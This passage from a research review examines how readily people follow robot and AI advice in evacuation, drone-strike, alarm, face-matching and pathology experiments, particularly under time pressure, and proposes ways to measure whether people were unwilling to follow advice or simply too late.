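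Three of the same researchers, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), got a different result online in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*. They asked people to find their way out of a virtual maze twice, and participants chose before each round whether to use a robot guide. One version gave them 60 seconds to escape a simulated emergency, and the other offered a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds. The table covers people who used the robot in the first round.

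| Used the robot again | After it succeeded | After it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated emergency | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |
| Money bonus | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |

In the emergency version, a single failure nearly halved the share of people who used the robot again. The type of failure, whether a roundabout route or a stop before the exit, made no clear difference. In the bonus version, many people kept using a robot they said they didn't trust, some out of curiosity and others because they thought it was better than no help.

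The researchers submitted the maze paper in March 2015, before they presented the smoke experiment, so the maze result is not a failed replication. The two tasks also differ in ways that could explain the results. In the maze, people had seen the robot fail at the task they needed it for, whereas in the smoke experiment it had only been bad at finding a meeting room. Participants also chose a guide before the maze clock started, so the maze result doesn't show how they would respond to a direction given during an emergency.

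Later virtual evacuations produced much lower rates. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports an experiment in which either one robot led the person to the exit, or several robots stood along the route and each directed the person to the next.

| Situation | One robot leads | Several robots direct |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
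| Earlier mistake | 60% | 19% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | under 12% | 3% |

The crowd reduced how often people followed the robot more than the robot's earlier mistake did. People in the smoke experiment saw no crowd leaving by another route, which may be one reason they all followed the robot. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) ran a similar simulation in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* and found that people were more likely to go against the crowd if the robot explained its directions.

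Physical tests have not settled which rates are realistic. Wagner reports mixed results from his laboratory's attempts to confirm its simulations with physical experiments. He also describes another team's trial of a physical robot, in which only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot's guidance.

### Changing a decision after a robot disagrees

None of these experiments recorded people's own choices just before they got the advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) recorded them in a simulation of drone strikes, described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say from memory whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer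 before deciding whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory (135 people) and 67.3% online (423 people). When it agreed, they changed their answer in only 1.2% and 2.2% of cases. Correcting for this background rate of changing one's mind barely alters the first two figures. The robot therefore had a large influence, even though its advice was worthless and it had told participants it could be wrong.

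In the laboratory, people who kept their answer despite the robot's objection had been more confident in it at the start (66 out of 100) than those who changed theirs (49). The task deliberately left people unsure, and nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not discover that its advice was random. They could also take as long as they liked to decide. The high rates therefore show how often uncertain people can follow a robot's advice without time pressure.

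People's own accounts can give a different impression. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a machine could understand morality, and none of those advised by the robot described following it blindly. But these are written explanations, and people may not notice or admit how much advice influenced them.

### Comparing the tasks

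The table brings these results together and adds DroneWorld, the simulation described earlier in which a voice named problems for people to click on.

| Task | Time allowed | Accuracy of the advice | What counted as following | Following rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying targets, instant advice | 2.5 s | 78% | Answer matched the advice | 87% of right advice, at most 50% of wrong |
| Identifying targets, delayed advice | 0.9 to 1.6 s after the advice | 90% | Answer matched the advice | 90% of right advice, at most 39% of wrong |
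| Protective gear, 24 buildings | No deadline reported | 80% or 100% | Choice of gear matched the advice | About 76% in the baseline group |
| Protective gear, 45 buildings | No deadline reported | 89% | Choice of gear matched the advice | 54% to 77% |
| Light or heavy armour | No deadline reported | 70% | Choice of armour matched the advice | About 85% of first suggestions |
| Smoke in a real building | No deadline reported | Half saw poor guidance beforehand | Went where the robot directed | 26 of 26 |
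| Virtual maze, emergency version | 60 s to escape, but none for the choice | Succeeded or failed in round one | Chose the robot again | 97% after success, 52% after failure |
| Virtual evacuation, one robot leading | No deadline reported | With or without an earlier mistake | Followed the robot | Under 12% to 75% |
| Simulated drone strikes | Unlimited | Random | Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58% and 67% |
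| DroneWorld, full alerts | Up to about 16 s | 100% | Correct click by the end of the scene | 98% |

The rates range from under 12% to 100%, but averaging them would be meaningless because the rows measure different things. The drone-strike figures cover only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed, while most of the others include cases in which people would have made the same choice anyway. The maze figures measure people's choice of a guide, not whether they followed a particular instruction.

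The participants also had little to lose. Most risked a few seconds of waiting or a simulated death, and the researchers in the maze experiment paid everyone the full bonus. A professional can be hurt, or hurt others, by following bad advice or ignoring good advice, so higher stakes could raise or lower the rate. In the maze, 85% of people chose the robot in the first round when money was at stake, but only 70% did when they had to imagine an emergency. Some said they were unwilling to trust a machine with their survival. The robots also looked different in the two versions, so the stakes may not explain the whole gap.

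Training could matter as much. The West Point cadets are the only group in the table's source studies with an obvious professional connection to the task, and they were still students. Experienced operators will often know what to do without advice, and may be confident enough to reject advice that is wrong. But airline pilots have learned to obey certain instructions at once, and none of these participants had. Holbrook and colleagues call for tests with military, police and emergency medical staff. Baker and colleagues add that real drone operators would usually be flying while looking for targets, which could make them more or less likely to accept wrong advice.

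AI assistants in laboratory studies also make mistakes far more often than a well-tested operational system should. An operator who has used an assistant for months without seeing it fail may respond very differently to its first mistake than a volunteer who has seen several in an afternoon.

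## Which features of a task lower the following rate?

Some features of a task make people less willing to follow advice, while others only slow them down, so that more of their responses miss the latency threshold. Suppose the drone operator from earlier, who eventually follows 63% of suggestions with a median delay of 1.6 seconds, becomes either less willing or slower.

| Operator | Corrected rate at 2 s | Corrected rate at 8 s |
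|---|---|---|
| As before | 39% | 63% |
| Takes twice as long to respond | 15% | 57% |
| Is willing to follow fewer suggestions | 15% | 24% |

A log that stops at 2 seconds cannot show whether operators became slower to follow the advice or less willing to follow it. Designers need to know which, because earlier or shorter messages may help operators who are too slow but will not make them more willing.

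### False alarms

After many false alarms, people tend to answer later ones slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarms' accuracy, answering roughly a quarter when a quarter were true. The others answered nearly all of them or nearly none.

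Matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. If 75% are true, someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, but someone who answers three quarters of them at random is right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. The best choice also depends on the stakes. If q is the chance that an alarm is true, c the cost of answering it and L the loss from ignoring a real emergency, answering is worthwhile when

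q · L > c

If answering an alarm takes 5 seconds from other work and missing an emergency loses 100 seconds, people should answer any alarm that has more than a 5% chance of being true.

Professionals also ignore unreliable alarms. In a test with 122 airport security screeners, one version of an automated explosives detector had a false-alarm rate of 20%, and only 30% of its alarms were correct. When the explosives were hard to spot, screeners ignored about half of its correct alarms.

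Frequent false alerts don't always make people ignore true ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 conflict alerts from real air traffic control, 45% of which were false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody responded to, but there was no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came, so they were evidently not waiting for the system to find conflicts.

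A low following rate is not enough to show a cry-wolf effect. Across the centres, 28% to 58% of alerts were false. If controllers had acted on every true alert and ignored every false one, the following rate would still have ranged from 72% down to 42%. A test for the effect should compare responses to true alerts only.

Missed emergencies affect people's behaviour differently from false alarms. Earlier evidence indicated that false alarms reduce compliance (acting when the alarm sounds), whereas misses reduce reliance (assuming all is well when it is silent). *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) used a simulated drone mission to separate these effects, with participants navigating, searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students do a tracking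 task while monitoring a system. In that study, however, false alarms reduced both behaviours, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance. False alarms therefore threaten the following rate more than misses do, because the rate covers only what people do after a suggestion.

Features of a task can make operators both less willing to follow advice and slower to act on it. An operator who distrusts an alarm may check the instruments before acting, and if the check takes two seconds, a careful response will be counted as a refusal under a short latency threshold.

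### Workload and competing tasks

A busy person may not notice a suggestion. Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2014), in *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, asked 28 general-aviation pilots to make two landings in a simulator. An alarm sounded during both, but in one the pilots also had to deal with a dangerous shift in the wind. All 28 noticed the alarm in the calmer landing, but 11 (39%) failed to report it or respond appropriately in the difficult one. Of the pilots who made the calmer landing first, only three missed the alarm in the difficult one, so hearing it beforehand seems to help.

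Competing tasks can keep pilots from noticing an alarm. These pilots have not refused the advice, but they never respond, so a longer latency threshold would not raise the count of responses. On a curve of following against time, they lower the level at which the curve flattens, just as refusals do. Competing tasks can also delay people who did notice the alarm, because they have to finish something or free a hand first. A longer threshold would include those responses.

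A heavier workload can lead people to use automation more, since accepting help can save effort. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied a task in which people matched missiles to missions and the timing requirements changed towards the end. Under this pressure, participants used the automation more often, though they did not clearly change how they solved the problem. This result concerns how often people asked for the computer's help rather than whether they followed it, so it only suggests that busy people may become more willing to accept advice, if they notice it.

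### The person's own view of the situation

People defer to automated advice less often when they are sure of their own judgement. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They answered once, saw the decision of a simulated facial-recognition system, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

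When people changed their answers, they almost always moved towards the system's verdict. For every 100 wrong first answers, they made about 70 changes if they had called the first answer a guess, 43 if they had said "probably" and 25 if they had said "definitely". These ratios approximate how often people switched when the system disagreed with them, because the system was usually right and so mostly disagreed with wrong answers. But confidence was a weak guide to accuracy, since 26% of the "definitely" answers were wrong.

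Professional experience can also lower the following rate. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. Reliance, scored from 0 (ignored the AI) to 1 (adopted its estimate), fell by 0.06 with each step up through four brackets of experience. That implies a difference of about 0.18 between the lowest bracket (under 5 years) and the highest (over 15), though only two participants were in the lowest.

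In another target-detection task, experts followed a decision aid more often than novices did, both when it reported a target and when it reported none. Experience does not necessarily lower the following rate, and experts may be better at judging when an aid is reliable.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, differences in general trust in the system accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in compliance between people. Participants accepted 68% of the advice on trials where the automation made an error.

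This mainly affects whether people are willing to follow the advice, although resolving a disagreement also takes time. It is also a reason to correct for background matches, where people would have done what the advice recommended anyway, as can happen when air traffic controllers receive advice in their own style.

### Advice that reverses what the person is doing

To follow advice that contradicts their current action, people must accept that they were wrong and then undo the action. Laboratory experiments mostly test whether people accept the correction. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who saw the AI's verdict only when it contradicted their own followed the AI less often than people who saw its advice under the other arrangement. The first group changed a wrong answer in 59% of cases when the AI was right, and a right answer in only 16% of cases when the AI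 was wrong.

In the American radar data, pilots were much less likely to follow TCAS advisories that opposed the aircraft's vertical motion. A descending aircraft has to stop descending before it can climb, but this delay explains little of the gap because the scoring rule allowed 15 seconds. Much of the gap comes from parallel approaches. Without those approaches, the published figures imply that pilots followed about 47% of opposing advisories and 61% of all advisories.

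### Long, late and replaced messages

A long message uses up time that the person needs for acting. Let s be the moment the assistant starts to speak, m the time until the useful words are understood, r the reaction time, and T the moment the advice expires. A response can begin in time only if

s + m + r ≤ T

Suppose a gap in traffic closes after 4 seconds, the assistant starts to speak after 1 second, and the driver needs 1.25 seconds to react. At 0.3 seconds a word, "Attention, car merging from the right, shift left" takes 2.4 seconds to say, so the driver would start to move at 4.65 seconds, after the gap has closed. If the message begins with "shift left", the driver can start at 2.85 seconds.

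Long messages can make people respond too late, but there is little evidence that they make people less willing to follow advice. In DroneWorld, participants resolved a slightly larger share of the full alerts than of the shortened ones, although the full alerts lasted over a second longer. Participants had several seconds to respond, so the extra length rarely left them too little time.

Replacing advice can have a much larger effect. This is probably why the obedient simulated pilots stopped following advice almost entirely when their reactions became 0.3 seconds slower. Real operators might also start ignoring an assistant that keeps changing its advice, but a test of that would have to give them enough time to respond to each message. Late advice does not necessarily lower the following rate. In the virtual-reality drone experiment, people followed delayed advice at least as often as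 instant advice, probably because the delayed advice was right more often.

### Time pressure: experiments that found more following

Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes people follow advice more or less. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) used a simulated drone task in which an automated aid helped people detect targets. People under time pressure depended on the aid more than people who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable, which suggests that people followed more of both its right and its wrong advice. Later research suggested that the benefit appears only when the target is hard to find.

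In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked 316 people online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules, and participants chose one of five medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw timers. One timer counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, but participants could continue after it reached zero.

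| When the recommendation appeared | Followed wrong or inferior advice, no timers | With timers | Average time, no timers | With timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 76 s | 41 s |
| After a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79 s | 55 s |

The rise from 41% to 59% is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of it probably reflects accidental agreement with the AI. People without AI also did worse with the timers, scoring 0.51 out of 1 compared with 0.66 without them, and people who make more mistakes will agree with bad advice by accident more often. The extra mistakes would account for about 3 of the 18 percentage points if they were all wrong medicines, spread evenly, and about 15 if they were all the inferior medicine. The researchers' measures do not show how often people followed the AI when it recommended the best medicine.

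In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between periods with and without timers. When bad advice came with the puzzle, they followed it 56% of the time with timers and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who had worked with timers kept working fast after the timers were removed, so the periods without timers were not a fair comparison.

Hua and colleagues removed the photographs after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. People changed their answers on 17.7% of trials after a 2-second view and 14.8% after a 10-second view, which the researchers interpret as greater reliance on the system after the shorter view. But the published averages imply that 37% of first answers were wrong after 2 seconds and 32% after 10 seconds. That is about 48 changes per 100 wrong first answers after the short view and 46 after the long one, so most of the increase came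 from people having more mistakes to correct.

When the system was wrong, accuracy fell between the first and final answers by 44% of its starting value when people saw the photographs for 2 seconds, 45% for 5 seconds and 31% for 10 seconds. People may have followed more wrong advice after the shorter viewing times, but with only two wrong verdicts per person at each viewing time, the difference was not statistically significant. Across all viewing times, people followed about half of the right verdicts that contradicted them and about 40% of the wrong ones.

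Rosbach and colleagues tested pathologists with a 10-second countdown. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, using the measure

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

where the three terms are the pathologist's final estimate, the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The formula can give a high score to someone who ignores the AI. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 50%, the AI also predicts 50%, and two weeks later the pathologist ignores the prediction and estimates 60%. The score is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. Hurried estimates may simply vary more, so part of the rise may have nothing to do with the AI.

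The pathologists gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 cases (7%) with the countdown and in the same number without it. A judgement counted as correct if it was on the right side of a 25% threshold for a genetic test. The AI was right in many of the 280 cases, so 7% is not the following rate for wrong advice. In the cases where the pathologists gave up a correct judgement, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it.

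In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave people 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. People used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds. According to a later summary of the experiment, this was because they caught fewer of the automation's errors, which means they followed more wrong advice.

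### Time pressure: experiments that found no change or less following

Other experiments found no such increase. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices 5 or 10 seconds to search an X-ray image for a gun or knife. An aid that was right 85% of the time displayed its advice just before the image appeared. Accuracy was 83.7% with 5 seconds and 90.4% with 10, but the researchers found no evidence that people depended on the aid more when they had less time.

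They suggest that earlier experiments used much stronger time pressure. Their aid also offered little help, since participants were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it. The scoring rule could also have hidden a change in how often participants followed the aid, because running out of time counted as answering "no threat". A participant who ran out of time would appear to follow the aid when it reported no threat and to reject it when it reported one.

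Rieger and Manzey reported two related experiments in 2022, with time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds. When advice came before people inspected an image, the shorter limit worsened performance with or without an aid. When advice came afterwards, the shorter limit worsened it only for people without an aid. Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as evidence that time pressure reduces reliance, whereas *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. Both can be true, because people can reject too much correct advice and also accept too much wrong advice.

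Salatino and colleagues gave 36 military cadets and officers 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone attack, with and without AI advice. The type of scenario is the only factor they report as affecting the share of attacks. The time limit could still have changed how often people followed the AI, because if it recommended attacking as often as holding back, people could have followed it more without attacking more. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had 4 seconds, and less responsible when the AI advised them.

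*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that time pressure can reduce following. Participants gave a first answer to spatial-reasoning or counting problems, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. They were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer to weigh it. The effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task.

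In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer to decide rejected more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. Their doubt may have caused the delay, since someone who plans to accept the advice can answer at once, while someone who doubts it may stop to think. The result therefore doesn't show that allowing people more time lowers the following rate.

### Does it matter which step runs short of time?

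One possible explanation for these differing results is that time pressure makes people more likely to follow advice when the hard part is checking it, and less likely when the hard part is reading it or carrying it out. The table compares this explanation with the most directly relevant experiments.

| Experiment | What people had less time for | Predicted change in following | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
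| Rice and colleagues | Looking for the target | Up | Up |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice with the puzzle | Solving the puzzle | Up | Up for bad advice |
| Tatasciore and Loft | Checking the choice of vehicle | Up | Up for wrong advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Examining the tissue | Up | Slightly up, on a doubtful measure |
| Hua and colleagues | Looking at the faces | Up | Little change per wrong first answer |
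| Rieger and colleagues | Searching the luggage | Up | No clear change |
| Cao and colleagues | Weighing the advice | Down | Down |

The first half of the idea has reasonable support. The luggage experiment doesn't fit, but its participants could do about as well without the aid. Time pressure may make people follow advice more often only when they expect the advice to be better than what they could work out in the time available.

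The second half depends on one experiment, and its result has another explanation. The participants had already given an answer when the advice appeared, so those who ran out of time could keep that answer. On this explanation, hurried people choose whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. The alien experiment does not fit this explanation well, because people who answered before seeing the advice also followed somewhat more bad advice with the timers. But the timers shortened both stages of that task, so the experiment does not settle the question.

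Evidence that people follow advice less often when it takes more work to carry out is weaker still. The drone pilots described earlier complied more often when they only had to accept a prepared change than when they had to enter one, but the computer made the change itself if they did nothing. The researchers also did not compare short and long deadlines.

A better test would vary, within one task, how hard the advice is to check and how hard it is to carry out. The experimenter could show a clear or cluttered image and require one key press or six. Participants would do every version with short and long deadlines. If the proposed explanation is right, the shorter deadline should increase following most when advice is hard to check and easy to carry out, and reduce it most when advice is easy to check and hard to carry out. The experimenter should also record the first of the six key presses,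 because someone who has entered four of them by the deadline was willing to follow the advice.

The distinction matters in control tasks because the operator is nearly always already doing something. If people in a hurry stick with what they are already doing, a pilot under pressure may continue the current manoeuvre, even though a volunteer at a screen would accept the computer's answer.

### Measuring whether people were unwilling or too late

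The corrected rate at time t can be written as the product of three quantities:

corrected rate = n · w · L(t)

Here n is the chance that the person notices and understands the suggestion, and w is the chance that someone who has understood it decides to take the suggested action because of it. L(t) is the share of those decisions that lead to a matching action within t seconds. If n is 0.9, w is 0.7 and L is 0.62 at 2 seconds, the rate is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.62, or 39%, as in the drone example. False alarms mainly lower w, competing tasks can lower n or L, and long messages mainly lower L, but the 2-second rate alone is not enough to tell which of the three has changed.

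A simulator experiment could estimate all three. The researcher would withhold some suggestions at random to measure the background match rate. For another random set, the simulator would keep both the suggestion and the opportunity to act on it open for, say, 15 seconds, without telling the operator. The rise of the corrected curve for those cases gives L(t), and the level where it flattens is n · w. The extra time lets operators respond who would have been too late for an ordinary suggestion, but it doesn't change the response of those who are unwilling to follow it.

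To separate n from w, the researcher could freeze the simulator after some of the response windows close and ask the operator what the last suggestion was and whether they meant to follow it. This keeps the time pressure, which a pause before the decision would remove. With 50 questions and a true n of 0.9, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. The simulator should freeze after both followed and missed suggestions. If it froze only after misses, operators might learn to follow advice just to avoid the interruption.
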